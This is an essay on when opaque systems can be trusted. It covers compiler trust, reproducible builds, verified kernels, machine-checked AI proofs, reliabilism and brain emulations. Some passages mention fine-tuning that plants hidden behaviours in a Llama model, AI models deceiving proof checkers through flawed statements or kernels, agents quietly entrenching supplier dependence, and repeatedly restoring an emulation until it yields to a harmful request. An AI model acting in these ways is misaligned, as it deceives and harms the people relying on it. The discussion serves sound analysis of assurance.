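Knowing a design in advance also allows test results to count as fresh support for it, because nobody chose the design to fit them. If someone sees the results first and chooses an explanation of the program because it fits them, those results can't also count as fresh support for that explanation. They can still support an explanation that someone works out after the tests from the program's internals, without looking at the results, because that explanation doesn't depend on them.

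### Whether the design describes the program that runs

Even an excellent design gives little reassurance if the program on the computer doesn't follow it. Programmers write source code, but computers run a compiler's translation of it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, concluded that clean source code doesn't guarantee a clean compiled program, because the compiler may insert malicious code. He warned that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you" if the code comes from people you have no reason to trust. He suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, which would leave users dependent on testimony.

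Engineers have since found ways to replace much of this trust with checks that anyone can carry out. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, analysed one such check for compilers written in their own language. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result will usually contain different bytes from the suspect compiler, because compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies.

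The tester then uses this new version to compile the same source code again. A compiler's output depends on how it behaves, so if the suspect compiler matches its source code, the final result should be identical to it, bit for bit. If it is, an attacker could have escaped detection only by corrupting the second compiler too, or by breaking another of the method's assumptions. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry. The method doesn't show that the source code itself is good.

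Reproducible builds allow a similar check on ordinary programs. heise online's *Debian 14* defines a reproducible package as one that is bit-identical whenever someone builds it from the same source code in the same build environment. If several people build a package independently and get the file its supplier distributes, they know that nobody tampered with it on the supplier's computers. They could still all be using the same corrupted compiler, so Wheeler's check is useful as well.

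In May 2026, the release team of Debian, a free operating system, began to keep new packages out of the next version's testing area if nobody could reproduce them, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*. The rule also blocks updates that stop an existing package from being reproducible. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, over 98% of packages already passed on every type of processor. In a follow-up message, Gevers said there would be exceptions but hoped there would be fewer over time.

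The strongest check is a proof about the compiled file itself. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended seL4's proof from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 instructions that the processor runs. They had tried a verified compiler, CompCert, but it might have interpreted some of the kernel's C code differently from the existing proof, so they used an ordinary version of GCC and checked its output.

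One tool converted the C code into a diagram of simple steps and branches, using exactly the same interpretation of the code as the existing proof. Another tool used a detailed mathematical model of the processor to derive a description of what the compiled instructions do, and proved that description correct. The team converted the description into the same kind of diagram. Automatic provers then showed that the compiled code does only what the C code allows.

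With this proof, it doesn't matter whether the compiler has been tampered with or follows the C standard, provided its output for this program is right. To cover every function in the original proof, Sewell and colleagues had to compile the kernel with less optimisation than usual, which made its operations 15–20% slower. Their proof leaves out the assembly code and the instructions that control hardware directly. They also had to trust their own tools and the model of the processor, which Myreen and another researcher had tested against real chips. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists such proofs for the ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V versions of the kernel.

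### What AI developers know in advance

None of these checks does the same job for a trained network. Barez and colleagues point out that developers design how the network learns but not what it learns. According to the website of the research group Logical Hacking, industrial standards for safety and security usually expect source code that engineers can compare with a specification, but a neural network has no human-readable description of exactly how it behaves.

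Suppose a developer published a network's training data, training program and random starting values. If others repeated the training and got exactly the same parameters, they would know that the network came from that recipe and that nobody had altered it afterwards. (This would be hard, partly because rounding errors vary between computers and partly because few organisations could afford to retrain a leading model.) They could also search the data for examples that might teach the network something harmful. But they still wouldn't know what it had learned, because the recipe specifies only how to adjust the network's parameters. For a reproducible Debian package, they would have source code that specifies what the program does at each step.

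The difficulty comes from training, not from neural networks as such. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns short, human-written programs into transformers. One of their programs calculates the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, c, x, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The program marks each symbol 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to the current position. Attention layers already calculate weighted averages, so Tracr only has to set the parameters so that all the symbols up to that point get equal weight. The result runs like any other transformer, but people know what every part is for. They can prove that, apart from rounding, it gives the right answer for any sequence short enough to fit.

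Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings they already knew. Someone has to write the program that Tracr turns into a network, so it doesn't offer a way to build a verified chatbot. People mostly train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising pedestrians.

If training happened to produce exactly the same parameters as Tracr, the two networks would be like the two memory sticks. The proof would apply to both, but someone with only the trained network would have to discover the program in it.

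### When the knowledge goes out of date

Knowledge of a system's design applies only to the version that people designed. Developers often fine-tune a finished network, which means training it further on new examples, and this can change every parameter slightly. A proof about the old parameters doesn't apply to the new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant hidden behaviours in a Llama model. Even a perfect understanding of the original model wouldn't have revealed these behaviours, because that model didn't have them.

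The same problem arises with designed software. Strigini and Povyakalo treat a program with a corrected fault as a new product that needs a new estimate of p. But a programmer can see which lines have changed and often work out which parts of the proof they affect. When every parameter in a network has changed a little, there is no short list of changes to check. Someone might still be able to prove that the new network's outputs stay close to the old one's, as Ladner and Althoff bounded the difference between part of GPT-2 and its stand-in.

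Frequent updates also undermine the stage-by-stage approach that aviation uses. A year of safe flying counts as evidence about the next year only if the software stays the same or engineers can show that the changes don't matter. If a company replaces its model every few months, some of its evidence stops applying each time.

A brain emulation that can learn will change without anyone updating it, because its experiences alter the connections between its neurons. If researchers copied both the connections and the rules by which they change, the part-by-part argument still applies, and the emulation will learn what its original would have learned from the same experiences. But the results of memory or personality tests will gradually go out of date, because after a year the emulation will no longer be in the state that the researchers scanned and tested.

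A proof could stay valid longer if it relied only on the rules and held for every state they allow. seL4's invariants hold in this way, however long the kernel has been running and whatever is in its memory. Nobody has anything similar for a brain. The alternative is to restart the emulation regularly from a saved copy, which would keep the old test results relevant but erase everything the emulation had learned since the copy was made.

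### Whether high assurance requires understanding the design

Bloomfield and Rushby defend a version of the claim that people need to know how a system works. They argue that because testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates, as the calculation above shows, assessors need strong prior confidence that the system has few or no faults. Assessors get this confidence by examining the design and finding good reasons why the system will behave properly in all circumstances. AI systems that learn from examples don't offer such reasons, because developers arrive at the systems' behaviour by experiment.

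Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the learned parts of a system as little as possible and guarding them with simpler parts that engineers understand. They note that engineers developed very similar methods years ago for "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree", meaning programs they wanted to use in critical systems despite lacking good evidence of how they were made. On this view, engineers should treat a large neural network in much the same way as the program on the unlabelled memory stick.

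Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with what they call the "trustworthiness" perspective, whose supporters try to assure the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. They welcome this work and think both approaches have merit, but they argue that making a system more reliable doesn't by itself justify a claim about how rarely it will fail. They also think supporters often don't assess realistically how much harm a system could do, or how confident people need to be that it won't.

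One reply is that proof can provide the prior confidence without understanding, as it did for the collision-avoidance networks. But Bloomfield and Rushby observe that robustness guarantees have so far worked only for relatively simple systems, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Such proof may be possible for the largest models, but no method is currently available.

Another reply is that many uses don't need such low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that for moderate risks, testing and experience can provide most of the assurance, with only modest analysis. The disagreement is about which risks are moderate. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. On this view, driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer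 than human drivers, which would bring them close to the standard for airliners.

That is a prediction about public opinion, and the evidence so far is mixed. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, lost its San Francisco licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit, though the company's poor initial response probably contributed. Waymo still operates in several cities, and its serious-injury rate is well below the human benchmark, but not 100 times lower. A much larger fleet would cause more deaths, and people might then become less tolerant.

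Understanding every part of a system may also give less protection than the argument assumes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail because components that each work correctly interact in ways nobody expected. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, as it was designed to do.

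## Checking the result instead of the system that produced it

When a system's job is to answer questions, people may not need to trust the system, because they can check each answer. Suppose a mathematician, a neural network or a brain emulation reports that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. If the report includes the factors 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying them.

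Finding the factors takes more work than checking them. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to get to 83. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can factor it immediately as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Whoever checks the answer doesn't need to know which method the stranger used. The difference in work grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in microseconds, but no publicly known method would let it recover them from their product in a lifetime.

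Nobody has verified the stranger, so the argument about opaque systems still stands, but for this purpose it doesn't matter. The answer does have to come with the right kind of evidence. If the stranger said that 8053 is prime, no single multiplication would confirm it. (It is prime, as 24 divisions show, and mathematicians have found shorter certificates for large primes.)

### Checkers, certificates and proofs attached to code

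In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which test another program's answer to one question while treating that program as a black box. An earlier method by Rūsiņš Freivalds illustrates the idea by checking matrix multiplication. Suppose a program multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and returns a table C. The standard method takes a billion multiplications. To check the answer, a computer picks a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list and A by the result, and compares this with C times the list. The check takes about three million steps. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random list.

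Blum and Kannan's checkers can also run the program on further inputs. Suppose the program outputs that two networks of dots and lines have different shapes. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles its dots and runs the program again to compare the result with the first network. The output should be "same" if the checker picked the first network and "different" if it picked the second. If the program was wrong and the two networks really have the same shape, the shuffled network contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program's output fails the check about half the time.

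A certifying algorithm returns evidence, called a certificate, along with its answer. Suppose a host asks a program to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together. The certificate is a seating plan if one exists, and otherwise a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. The host can check either one by eye.

Some certificates are far too big for a person to check. In 2016 mathematicians asked how far they could colour the whole numbers red or blue without any a, b and c that satisfy a² + b² = c² all being the same colour. They found a colouring that works up to 7,824, and the colouring itself is the certificate. The computer proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 took up 200 terabytes.

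George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) lets a user check programs from untrusted suppliers. The user sets a safety policy, for example that a program may read incoming network data but write only to a small area of memory. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The user's computer works out from the program what has to be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

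| Method | What the producer must supply | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Program checker | Answers, sometimes to extra questions | Usually random choices, and a test faster than solving the problem |
| Certifying algorithm | An answer and a certificate | A simple test for certificates |
| Proof-carrying code | A program and a proof that it obeys the policy | The policy and a small proof checker |

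None of these methods requires knowing how the system works internally. Sewell and colleagues took the same approach with seL4, checking the compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler.

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, objects that the checker needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. The chain typically ends with a person, whose internal workings nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that checking can make an error less and less likely but never rule it out. This is true, but it is much easier to be confident in a multiplication that checks a stranger's answer than in the stranger, and other people can repeat the multiplication.

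### Proofs of open problems by AI models

In mathematics, the certificate can be a machine-checked proof. Until recently, such proofs took experts months or years to write. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from being able to fill in and verify the details of his papers. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not imagined AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years.

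On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an internal model. The manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the manuscripts came with a complete proof in the proof assistant Lean, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), and within a day it had withdrawn three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

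The model had solved fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. That record would be a poor reason to trust its next answer. But if Lean accepts a proof, the model's failures on other problems don't matter.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result that OpenAI announced on 26 October shows how the work divides between Lean and its human readers. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

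Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its running time has an exponent proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), rather than cn. The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is therefore false.

Testing could not have established this. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so anyone who ran the program would see only exhaustive search.

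Lean's kernel checked that every step of the formal proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. People still had to read the theorem's statement to see whether it was about ordinary 3-SAT. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the theorem describes a machine that counts the solutions of formulas written in a standard encoding, within a certain running time. Any of those definitions could have been wrong. For example, if the encoding had padded every formula with 2ⁿ blank symbols, exhaustive search would have satisfied the theorem, because it allows extra time for longer inputs. The proof would then have had no bearing on the hypothesis. Readers also had to check which axioms the proof used, because Lean lets people assume a statement instead of proving it.

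Szeider read the statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound. The exponent in the Lean theorem contains (log log n)² where the manuscript has log log n. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but Lean has not checked the manuscript's stronger one.

People could accept the result before they understood the proof. Fortnow had not verified it but wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and the paper's web page lists human understanding of it as "some parts". Other researchers soon published simpler proofs for people who wanted to know why the hypothesis fails. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes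 the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

Confidence in the theorem therefore depends on the kernel and the statement, not on the model. The model could have deceived people only through a flaw in the kernel, like the one behind the forged Collatz proof, or through a statement that its readers misunderstood.

The same check works on proofs written by people. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math used AI to formalise it in November 2026 and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

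### When Lean checks a different statement

A paper described as "checked in Lean" may have a main theorem that Lean hasn't checked. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code and reported, in a blog post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard pointed out that OpenAI had never said the code covered everything.

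In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also say that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to rely on the papers for that claim.

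Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. They also show that translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. This is a good reason not to trust a written proof just because Lean accepted related code. But the formal theorem doesn't depend on the written proof, so if it states the intended result correctly, that result is true even if the paper's argument is wrong.

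People can often check a statement even if its proof is far too long to read. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. The theorem itself takes one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Leech and colleagues give the example of a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which makes it hard to hide a trick. Checking a statement is much harder if it depends on hundreds of new definitions, because a mistake in any of them can change the statement's meaning.

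### AI-written programs with proofs

AI models can also write programs and prove that the programs meet a specification. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues tested this with 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of the difference, though the tasks also differed between languages. On VERINA, another 2025 benchmark, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of 189 tasks but successful proofs for under 4%.

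These rates are out of date. The AI-written compression library and the proofs for 123 open-source libraries described earlier both date from 2026. Even a low success rate doesn't let bad programs through. If 27% of attempts pass, the checker rejects the other 73%, and the user loses only the time and computing power spent on them.

A wrong specification is more dangerous because nothing rejects it. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. In VERINA, the best model wrote a fully correct specification for only 51% of the tasks.

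Other mistakes come from the language the specification is written in. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives less than zero, so 300 − 500 is 0. Suppose a bank uses natural numbers to specify that no withdrawal may leave a negative balance. Every program meets this specification, including one that pays out €500 from an account holding €300 and records a balance of zero. People can catch some of these mistakes by testing the specification on programs they know to be wrong. If one of those programs meets the specification, the specification needs another condition.

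### Answers that nobody can check

All these methods require a statement of what counts as a right answer and a check that takes less work than redoing the task. A chess program that announces mate in three can list its reply to every defence, and a player can work through them. If it reports only that a quiet opening move is the best one available, checking this could take as much searching as finding the move. A bank that uses a network to assess mortgage applications has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. For most of what people ask a general-purpose model to do, nobody can state what counts as a right answer.

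A certificate also covers only the answer it comes with. After 1,000 correct factorisations, a model's next one may be wrong, so somebody has to check that one too. Checking the answers is enough only if the model does nothing except produce them. A model could prove theorems while also breaking into other people's computers, and checking its proofs would not reveal the break-ins.

An agent that acts for months can do harm that no single check would catch. If an agent handles a company's purchasing, the company could require a proof that each order stays within budget, much as Necula's users required a proof about memory. But these proofs wouldn't show whether the agent had chosen good suppliers or was gradually making the company dependent on one of them.

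The same is true of an emulated person. If an emulated mathematician proved a theorem in Lean, people could accept the proof without asking whether the emulation was faithful. But if it sat on a jury, no certificate could show that its verdict was right, even though it could give reasons for the verdict.

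## Trust without knowledge of the mechanism

Courts accept verdicts from jurors, patients let surgeons operate on them, and parents leave their children with babysitters, though nobody understands how these people's brains work or has proved that they will do the job well. If this trust is reasonable, there must be grounds for relying on an opaque system other than a proof or a check on each answer. Some of those grounds might also apply to a learned model or an emulated person.

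### Relying on something and trusting it

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. On her account, people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill and accept that they could be hurt if it is missing. A friend who gives away their secret lets them down. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could supposedly rely on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never offered to keep time for them.

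Goodwill can partly make up for a missing specification because it covers situations that nobody planned for. A reliable thermostat will keep the room at 20°C while the house fills with gas. Parents rarely give a babysitter a rule about gas leaks, but a babysitter who cares about the child will carry the child outside.

C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that doesn't require goodwill in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). To trust something in this sense is to rely on it and stop asking whether it is reliable. Climbers trust a rope if they don't think about its strength while they climb, and people trust an online calendar if they never wonder whether it has lost an appointment. Nguyen thinks people can even feel betrayed by such things, as they can by their own memory, because they have made these things part of how they think and act.

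A neural network may have no goodwill to count on. If so, Baier's kind of trust in it would be a mistake, although people could still trust the company that made it. Nguyen's kind of trust is possible and already common, but it needs better grounds than reliance does, because people who stop questioning a system also stop catching its mistakes. For example, a passenger asleep in the back of a self-driving car can't correct the errors that a driver watching the road could.

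### Opaque to whom

Whether a process is opaque depends partly on who is looking at it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes these elements to be the steps that justify the result. On this reading, a program that prints "hello world" isn't opaque to someone who knows how the processor's circuits work, because that person can justify every step. A process is essentially opaque to people if their limited time and mental capacity make it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. According to Humphreys, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

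Even a program whose design people understand well can be impossible to follow step by step. A weather simulation, for example, may carry out trillions of calculations based on textbook equations. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, given its data and hardware. Forecasters may know the algorithm and programmers may know the code without anyone knowing that a faulty memory chip corrupted yesterday's forecast. With a large neural network, engineers mainly lack functional transparency.

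Julian Newman argues that well-designed software isn't opaque, because its division into modules lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that modules work partly by hiding details from people who don't need them, so good design creates some opacity.

### Computational reliabilism

If people had to check every step before they could justifiably believe a result, scientists would have to give up most of their simulations. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a theory they call computational reliabilism, which runs roughly as follows:

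1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.
2. A computer simulation can be a reliable process even if nobody can follow all its steps.
3. People can find evidence that a simulation is reliable without following all its steps.
4. Therefore people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation.

The opening premise comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. People with good eyesight who see a cup on the table are justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about optics. Goldman didn't require a reliable process to be infallible. If a reliable machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but this doesn't follow if a bad machine made it by chance.

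In Goldman's theory, people don't need a reason to think that their eyesight is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons, because otherwise the theory couldn't explain why scientists test their simulations. Those reasons can depend on other processes. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may use a random-number generator to place the first residents. If the generator's numbers follow a pattern, the results are unreliable however good the rest of the program is. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

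Durán and Formanek describe several sources of evidence for a simulation's reliability. Researchers can check that the code solves the model's equations correctly, compare its results with measurements, look at how well the same methods have worked before, and consult experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself, though it carries more weight in climate science, where data for testing a simulation are scarce.

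Another source of trust is agreement between different models. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both gave almost the same date for the peak, but 5 to 10% more of the population was infected in the regional model, because it assumed that people within a region mix evenly. The agreement is a reason to believe the date, but a limited one, because both simulations started from the same conditions, and a mistake there could have made both dates wrong.

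In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies the theory to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the view that people can justify an algorithm's outputs only by showing how its internal mechanism produced them. The extension is weaker for learned models than for simulations. A simulation of a bridge uses the laws of mechanics, which engineers have confirmed on many other structures, so they have some reason to believe its results even for an unusual bridge. A network trained on photographs of bridges isn't built on confirmed laws like these. Checking its code shows that the computer carries out the network's calculations correctly, but not that those calculations give correct answers about bridges, so the case for trusting the network depends almost entirely on its track record.

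### Reliable for which cases

A system's track record comes from past conditions, and it can be hard to know whether they apply to the next case. In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. It did well on new images from those two places but clearly worse on images from Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health, and networks could identify where an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A network could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital.

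Suppose a doctor in Indiana is deciding whether to believe this network's diagnosis. The doctor could describe the process that produced it as "the network reading a chest X-ray" or as "the network reading a chest X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital". The process is more reliable under the first description than under the second, and reliabilism doesn't specify which one to use. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998.

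Defenders of reliabilism can reply that people can settle the description in advance. A manufacturer could state that its network is for adults at certain hospitals, test it on such patients, and make no claim about anyone else. This is sensible, but it requires people to know which differences matter, and nobody would have listed the hospital's identity as a medical symptom. Using narrower groups also leaves less evidence about each one. By the 3/λ rule, 3,000 tests without an error rule out an error rate above 0.1%. If the tests are split equally among 30 groups of patients, each group gets only 100, which can't rule out an error rate of just under 3% in that group.

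People rely on eyesight even though it has the same problem, but they know from long experience that it works badly in fog, and optics explains why. Understanding a mechanism can help people choose the right group of cases before anything goes wrong. Without that understanding, they have to find out through testing which cases differ, often after the system has made mistakes.

In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) defends reliabilism against Humphreys's view that serious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. Suppose a program translates 10,000 medicine leaflets and gets only one wrong, but that leaflet tells patients to take ten times the correct dose. One answer is to separate believing from acting. A success rate of 99.99% may justify believing that a given leaflet is correct, but not printing it before a pharmacist has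 read it.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that an assessment should include the ethical stakes, and that judging a system's reliability requires considering the people who use it. For example, a pharmacist who approves leaflets makes the whole process more reliable only if they read each one carefully. Schmidt and Blatt expect such assessments to need institutions that divide the work, since one person can rarely do all of it.

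### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers think people who insist on understanding AI hold it to a standard they don't apply to each other. John Zerilli and colleagues argued this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Judges explain their decisions by giving reasons, not by describing their neurons, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they decided something. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people should expect from algorithms roughly the kind of explanation they expect from one another.

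Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation, partly because medical explanations are often wrong.

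A trial of heart drugs supports London's point. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. By comparing outcomes, the trial showed that doctors who relied on this mechanism were harming their patients. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

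Aspirin also shows that a drug can be used for decades before a serious danger is discovered. It had been in use for some 80 years when, around 1980, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. John Vane had already explained how aspirin relieves pain, but his explanation hadn't revealed the danger either.

These cases are good evidence against requiring an explanation for every system. But people know several other things about doctors, so the cases don't show that relying on a neural network is as justified as relying on a doctor.

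Doctors have human brains, so other people can often predict their mistakes by imagining themselves in the same position. Hospital managers, for example, know not to let surgeons operate after two nights without sleep. Changing a few pixels in an image can make a network mistake a pedestrian for something else, which nobody would predict from their own experience. Predicting people's behavior this way is still fallible, as it is when confidence tricksters deceive their victims.

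People may also trust someone because they have known them for years, perhaps including times when that person could have gained by lying, but developers often replace an AI model within months. Long acquaintance can't be essential to trust, though, because patients trust surgeons they have just met. They rely on other people's acquaintance with the surgeon, through medical schools, licences and colleagues. Similar institutions could assess AI models, provided they reassess each new version.

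Accountability is a further reason to expect people to behave well. Careless surgeons can lose their licences and reputations, and most surgeons would feel terrible about hurting a patient. It is unclear whether anything comparable would influence a neural network. The law can still penalise the company that sells the network, which gives the company a reason to test it well, but penalties work less well if the company can't predict which mistakes the network will make.

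Finally, a model can handle far more cases than one person can. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 225 days a year, will see 135,000 in a 30-year career. A model that answers a million medical questions a day will answer that many in a little over three hours. A colleague with different training may notice an error caused by a doctor's blind spot, but a second opinion from the same model may repeat the error. Drugs can reach millions of people too, so regulators require trials in stages and collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. A model's reach is therefore more a reason to introduce it gradually and watch the results than to demand an account of its mechanism.

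### An emulation of someone kind

Durán surveys the debate among philosophers about whether AI systems could have the "extra factor" that would make it right to trust them as well as rely on them. For Baier that factor is goodwill, which an accurate emulation of a kind person might have.

In one thought experiment, a computer file perfectly emulates a particular adult who is very clever and kind. Nobody can interpret the file, and random changes to it usually stop it from working. This would be a good situation for safety. Even without understanding how the file works, people could run many copies at high speed and give them plenty of time to work out how to build safe AI.

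Trust in a person carries over to an emulation of their brain only if the person really was kind, the emulation is faithful, and it is in circumstances like those in which people knew the person. If people are 95% sure of each condition, the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85%. Running more copies doesn't help, because if the original had a hidden weakness, all 1,000 copies would have it too.

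Real emulations would come with fidelity tests instead of a guarantee. Linssen and Koene point out that fidelity costs money because more detailed models need more data and computing power. Companies might therefore sell versions of different quality, and anyone dealing with an emulation would need to know which version it was. Linssen and Koene also allow for tests that compare an emulation with typical brains instead of with its original. Such tests could show that an emulation thinks like an ordinary person, but not that it has a particular person's kindness.

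Even a flawless copy of a person would live in different circumstances. At 100 times normal speed, an emulation would live through ten years in about 37 days, and a ten-second pause before someone answered it would seem to last nearly 17 minutes. This has never happened to anyone, so nobody knows how it would affect a kind person.

The people who run an emulation could also exploit it. Suppose it would agree to a certain harmful request only once in 1,000 differently worded attempts, on average. A human asked that many times would become suspicious, but someone with a saved copy of the emulation could restore it after every refusal, so that each request seemed to be the first. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one agreement would be about 63%. The emulation's kindness therefore gives other people little protection unless they can also trust whoever controls the computer.

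In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered whether brain emulations would be a safer route to very capable machines than other kinds of AI. People might understand the abilities of emulations better, and emulations might inherit human motives. But Bostrom noted that preserving someone's values might require a highly accurate emulation, and that people can be selfish and cruel. Even someone chosen for exceptional virtue might behave unpredictably after becoming far more intelligent and getting a chance to seize power. Research on emulation might also teach people enough about brains to build brain-like AI without human motives before anyone had a working emulation.

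Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that it might also be safer if researchers scanned brains before fully understanding them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They thought publishing the technology openly would make it safer if the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if computers were bound to be insecure.

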